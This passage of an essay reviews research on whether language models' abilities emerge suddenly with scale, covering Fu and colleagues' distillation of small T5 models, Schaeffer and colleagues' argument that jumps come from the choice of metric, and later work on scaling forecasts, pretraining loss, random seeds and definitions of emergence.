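Fu and colleagues based their main claim about emergence on how scores changed with model size. Before distillation, the original T5 models scored 1.8%, 0.85% and 0.73% on GSM8K validation problems at 250M, 760M and 3B parameters, so larger models did no better. After distillation, they scored 14.2%, 16.2% and 20.6%. FlanT5's scores also rose steadily with size, both before and after distillation. The team called these curves log-linear and concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning "might not be an emergent ability," since they saw no flat stretch followed by a jump.

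Size still matters. Between 250M and 11B, the distilled FlanT5 models gained about 8 points on the GSM8K test per tenfold increase in parameters. If that trend continued, a 175B model would reach about 37%, far below the teacher's 63.1%. Training still did a good deal to offset small size. At 3B, the original T5 scored 0.73% on the validation problems. Distillation alone raised that to 20.6%, instruction tuning alone to 13.5%, and both together to 23.8%.

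The published version of the paper has a more careful introduction. Fu and colleagues replaced the remark about emergence with a statement that, among models that have only been pretrained, chain-of-thought reasoning might exist only in large ones, while small models follow a log-linear curve after specialization. This claim is easier to defend because the experiment changed how the small models learned and did not contradict the results for untuned models.

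The teacher was a large model, with at least 175B parameters, so the experiment doesn't show that researchers could have managed without one. Fu and colleagues reply that people could write the training solutions instead. That is true in principle, but Wei and colleagues had turned to prompting partly because large sets of good written reasoning take so much work to produce. Using a large model made it much easier to produce the experiment's 130,000 solutions.

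Whether an 11B model can use what it learns from the solutions doesn't depend on where they came from. If "emergent" means that small models cannot have an ability, the distilled models are evidence against emergence, at least for grade-school arithmetic at a modest level. The objection does succeed against the claim that small models would have developed the ability without help. In practice, distillation let a university group in 2023 pay for a large model's output once and then run a small model on its own machines.

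### Smaller models since

Other researchers tried to keep the breadth that models had lost through specialization. In *The COT COLLECTION*, Kim, Joo and colleagues (2023) added written reasoning to a wide range of instruction-tuning tasks so that models under 100B parameters could reason step by step on tasks they had not been trained on.

Better pretraining also lowered the size thresholds. LLaMA-13B, a later model from Meta, beat the 175B GPT-3 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, according to *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). It did so with less training computation, thanks to more tokens and better-filtered data. Changing the training task also helps. In *On Emergence, Scaling and Inductive Bias*, Tay describes versions of PaLM that were also trained to fill in missing stretches of text from the words on either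 side. The 8B and 62B versions could match the ordinary 540B model on some tasks.

By 2025, Fu had come to think that fine-tuning could improve a model's reasoning without sacrificing its general ability. In the thesis, Fu calls this the aim of fine-tuning and says the mixture of training data is the key to achieving it. In experiments where models bargained with each other and received criticism from another model, Fu still found that a more demanding skill, improving repeatedly from such feedback, was probably emergent and limited to strong models that follow instructions well.

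In the thesis, complex reasoning is also an ability that emerges with scaling. This is compatible with the remark of January 2023, although the two seem to conflict. The remark was that scores do not stay flat and then jump as parameters increase, while the thesis is about computation and allows for smooth improvement. A log-linear curve is consistent with both. A small model can also improve with more computation if it is trained on more text, without adding parameters.

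Fu's account of what small models lack still contains a tension. He still holds that instruction tuning unlocks abilities already present after pretraining, because the tuning needs so little data. But distilling the T5 models also took little data compared with pretraining. By the same argument, the 3B T5 that solved under 1% of GSM8K validation problems already had some capacity for reasoning that prompting had failed to bring out.

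## Whether emergence is real or a product of measurement

GSM8K gives no credit for a solution that fails only at the last step, so a model that solves under 1% of its problems may be closer to solving them than its score suggests. Building on this possibility, Schaeffer and colleagues argued in a 2023 critique of emergence that many jumps in published curves come from the metric, the rule for turning a model's answers into a score, while the models improve steadily.

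### How steady improvement can look like a jump

Suppose a correct answer is *L* tokens long, and a model gets each token right with probability *p*, whatever happens with the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is then about

*p*ᴸ

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
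| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |

A researcher who counts wrong tokens sees steady progress. One who counts only perfect answers sees almost nothing and then a jump.

Accuracy depends on scale through cross-entropy loss, which falls smoothly as models grow. If the loss per token is ℓ, then the chance *p* of getting a token right is e^(−ℓ), and the chance of getting all *L* tokens of an answer right is e^(−*L*ℓ). In an invented example, each tenfold increase in parameters cuts the loss to a third, from 0.9 to 0.3 to 0.1. The chance of a perfect ten-token answer then rises from 0.01% to 5% to 37%.

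Small tests add to the effect. A model with a 0.1% chance of answering each problem perfectly will most likely score zero on a test of 100 problems and look completely incapable.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false. In a real solution, one early mistake can make every later step wrong. They use the formula as an approximation because it produces curves shaped like the published ones.

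### Three tests of the explanation

They first tested the idea on GPT-3, whose arithmetic was a leading example of emergence. They gave four versions, from 350M to 175B parameters, pairs of two-digit numbers to multiply and pairs of four-digit numbers to add. When they counted only exact answers, performance jumped with model size on problems whose answers had four or five digits. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to reach the right answer. The jump disappeared, and each larger model came closer to the right answer. With more test problems, they also found that even the smallest model gave exact answers more often than chance.

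The second test used published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. For each combination of task, metric and model family, Schaeffer and colleagues divided the overall change in performance by the typical change from one model size to the next. At most five of 39 metrics showed signs of emergence. Two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities in a list that Wei had compiled by hand. Multiple-choice grade gives a point if the model gives the correct option the highest probability.

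The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use those two metrics. A comparison on the same tasks is more informative. LaMDA's jumps under multiple-choice grade disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the correct value (1 for the right option, 0 for the others).

For the third test, the researchers deliberately created jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. They trained small networks to compress photographs and reconstruct them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. Other networks improved steadily at classifying handwritten characters, but the improvement looked sudden when the researchers gave credit only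 for getting three images in a row right.

The vision experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that a metric created any particular jump in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues limit their claim to some of the published abilities and say that language models may still have genuinely emergent ones. They also warn that with at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families, some combinations might show a jump by chance.

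### Exact answers and forecasts

Wei accepted that smoother metrics remove some of the jumps but denied that this makes emergence unimportant. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but it is still wrong, and any partial credit for it would be arbitrary. Wei also noted that changing the metric does not remove the break on a task of writing English in the phonetic alphabet, where even the cross-entropy loss bends sharply away from the trend from smaller models.

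The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory, that many real tasks are like clearing a hurdle. The height an athlete can jump rises gradually with practice, but the chance of clearing a one-meter hurdle rises quickly from almost zero to near certainty. Reasoning is especially like this, because a chain of steps succeeds only if every step does. On this view, *p*ᴸ describes the task itself and not only the metric. Barak adds that people may not know how to break a hard task into predictable parts until they have solved it. Even if they could forecast a model's loss perfectly, they might not be able to predict which new tasks it will solve.

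Schaeffer, Wei and Barak can therefore all accept that a model improves gradually while its exact-match score jumps. The remaining dispute is whether anyone can use the gradual improvement to forecast the jump. In 2023, Wei had seen no substantial evidence that this was possible.

Some has since appeared for GSM8K. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested the Pythia models, an open family with 14M to 12B parameters. On an ordinary test, even the largest does no better than chance at GSM8K. The researchers therefore had the models attempt each problem many times and estimated the pass rate, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is right. A model with a 0.1% chance per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000. The pass rates followed a smooth curve over about five orders of magnitude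 of training computation *C*:

−log(pass rate) = *E* + *A* / *C*^α

where the researchers fitted *E*, *A* and α to the data. They then forecast the largest model's result from those of cheaper ones. The forecasts were reliable only if the cheaper models included one trained with at least about a hundredth of the largest model's computation. The small models were clearly making progress that a normal test would miss, though with thousands of attempts per problem some of the right answers may have been lucky.

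Multiple-choice tests are harder to forecast. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced each step in the calculation of a score. On a set of difficult science questions, the log probability of the right answer was closely related to training computation (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. The right answer's share of the probability among the available options was as closely related for only about 40%. That share also depends on the wrong options, whose probabilities can rise along with that of the right one. Switching to the Brier score did not help. A continuous metric can therefore still be hard to predict, which weakens the 2023 paper's suggestion that continuous metrics are probably better for forecasting.

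Irregular scaling is also common. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the others, scores jumped, fell, rose and then fell, varied erratically or showed no trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes predicting task performance as a challenge, even with carefully constructed metrics.

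### Pretraining loss as the measure of scale

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng, Dong and Tang looked for jumps that would remain if the metric changed. They trained more than 30 models, from 300M to 32B parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They then plotted performance on 12 tests against pretraining loss, the average cross-entropy loss on the training text. Scores on eight of the tests improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), models stayed at chance level until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually.

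The researchers next rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and the threshold remained. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved somewhat before the threshold, but the models were not necessarily learning to answer. On four-option questions, a model that always puts all its probability on option A averages 1.5, and one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. A model that moves from the first strategy to the second halves its error without learning anything about the questions. Du and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the LaMDA results in the 2023 critique and estimated that only the largest model had beaten uniform guessing, although they had to guess how the critique normalized the scores.

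This is good evidence that some thresholds are more than artifacts of scoring. However, the team did not try continuous metrics on GSM8K, the test for which Schaeffer's explanation is most plausible. Improvement after the threshold was also gradual, so the result is better evidence that an ability is absent below a certain point than that performance suddenly jumps there.

Loss has an advantage over parameter count because it reflects how much a model has learned. Du and colleagues trained one 6B model on 33B tokens and another on 3 trillion, a difference that parameter count doesn't capture. The same amount of training computation can also produce different losses, depending on how developers divide it between model size and training text. In their results, models with the same loss scored about the same whatever their size, while models with the same training computation often scored differently.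 *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar pattern in small-scale experiments, where models of different sizes mostly gained an ability at about the same loss.

If loss determines when abilities emerge, a small model can gain them by training on more text, as long as its loss can fall far enough. This fits the later history of small models better than a fixed threshold of 62B or 175B parameters does. But loss also depends on the training text and on how a model divides words into tokens, so the figure of 2.2 does not apply to other developers' models. Lourie and colleagues found that changing the text used to measure loss could change which of two training datasets looked better for a task.

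### Chance in training

Most scaling curves show one model at each size. But training begins with random parameter values, and developers usually shuffle the data, so a second run with a different random seed produces a different model. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) measured this variation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small models from 200 seeds at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into one group that succeeded and another that failed. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A curve drawn from one run at each size could therefore look smooth or sudden, depending on the seeds.

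Zhao and colleagues still found the two groups when they replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer, so the difference between the groups was real. But the size at which a typical model succeeded did not reliably indicate the smallest size at which a model could succeed. Some models succeeded with only three layers, while most succeeded only at considerably larger sizes.

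Training large language models hundreds of times would cost too much, so the team instead reset the last layers of two Qwen models 80 times and trained them further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions in the mix, the 0.5B models split into a group scoring near 0% and a group scoring 25%, the level of guessing, or above. The 1.5B models consistently scored around 25% or higher. The low-scoring group had failed to learn the multiple-choice format, so the split reflects differences in learning the format more than differences in knowledge.

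Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, 2026) studied complete training runs of Pythia models with 14M to 410M parameters, using ten seeds per size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten models at 160M and all ten at 410M learned it, but some smaller models never did. The models that learned it did so abruptly, at a different point in each run, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the right token also jumped, so exact-match scoring cannot be the cause of the abruptness.

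The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, which determine how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. The researchers recovered most of the improvement by copying the new patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump. This is unusually direct evidence of a sudden change inside a model, although the models and tasks were much simpler than those in Fu's essay.

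The order in which models acquire abilities varies less than the timing. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.86 between the orders in different models when an ability counts as present once its score passes 0.5. The correlation falls to 0.53 when the cutoff is half of each model's best score, so this finding also depends on the measure.

### What should count as emergence

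*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that suddenness is the wrong thing to look for. In the study of complex systems, emergence means that a system has organized itself, abruptly or not, so that a simpler, higher-level description can predict its behavior. For example, engineers can predict the flow of water from bulk properties such as pressure without tracking every molecule.

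Evidence of emergence in a language model would have to come from inside the network, as a compact internal representation that the model relies on. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a model trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it, although others have described that representation as many separate rules of thumb. A computer program may start working suddenly when someone adds the last missing piece, but nobody would call that emergence. By this standard, neither a jump in a test score nor its disappearance under another metric settles whether an ability is emergent.

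*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2025) keeps a sudden jump in performance as a requirement for emergence and adds two more: several tasks must improve together, and the model must at that point learn some regularity they share. The researchers trained a model on an artificial language and tracked several metrics to guard against measurement artifacts. Performance on narrower tasks improved sharply once the model had learned the grammar and the rules about which words go together. These jumps came with more training data, not with more parameters.

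Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) raised a separate objection in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* After more than 1,000 experiments, they concluded that supposedly emergent abilities result from in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. Small models may be no more useful even if this is right, because if in-context learning itself improves with scale, they still lack whatever depends on it. Fu recommended large models partly because they can learn in context, so the objection affects the explanation of why large models do better more than it affects his advice to use them.

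### The critique and the essay's three abilities

The critique applies most directly to complex reasoning, because GSM8K problems take several steps and only the final answer counts. With worked steps in the prompt, LaMDA models with 420M, 8B, 68B and 137B parameters scored 0.4%, 1.6%, 8.2% and 14.3%, which looks like a flat stretch followed by a rise. If every problem took four independent, equally difficult steps, the chance of getting each step right would be the fourth root of the score, or 25%, 36%, 54% and 61%. These figures rise much more steadily, so the flat stretch may need no special explanation.

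The same rough calculation accounts for one of Wei's favorite examples, in which chain-of-thought prompting hurts small models and helps large ones. If the 8B LaMDA gets each step right about 36% of the time, it gets all four steps right 1.6% of the time, compared with 3.2% when it answers directly. The 137B model, at about 61% per step, gets all four right 14.3% of the time, compared with 6.5% when it answers directly. Gradual improvement on single steps is therefore enough to reverse the effect of the prompt.

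But the 8B model still gets more than 98% of the problems wrong, so a researcher who needs correct answers cannot use it. The critique explains why the improvement looks sudden, and the large model remains the better choice. Distillation challenged the essay's advice more seriously because it let small models solve more problems.

The critique has less to explain in reasoning with knowledge. Factual answers are often only a few tokens long, and Du and colleagues found that TriviaQA scores rose smoothly as loss fell, even though they counted only exact matches. Questions that need two facts are more like the mathematics problems, since both facts must be right. On MMLU, the threshold still appeared with continuous metrics, but the Qwen experiment suggests that learning the multiple-choice format could explain part of it.

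The essay's main evidence for robustness compared a prompted large model with a fine-tuned small one. It contained no curve across model sizes, so it had no jump that the choice of metric could have produced. In the letter-joining test, longer answers alone do not explain the drop in scores on longer names, especially for the smaller model. PaLM 62B was right on 85% of two-word names. If its errors were independent, it should have been right on 0.85², or 72%, of four-word names, but it scored only 13.4%. PaLM 540B was right on 99.4% of two-word names, so the same calculation predicts 99% on four-word names, but it scored 63%.

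Chance in training may matter more for robustness than for the other two abilities. The 40-digit addition problems tested models on unfamiliar data, since they were longer than any in training. Some models succeeded and others failed, even though they differed only in their random seed. Comparing one large model with one small model cannot show how much of the difference is due to chance.
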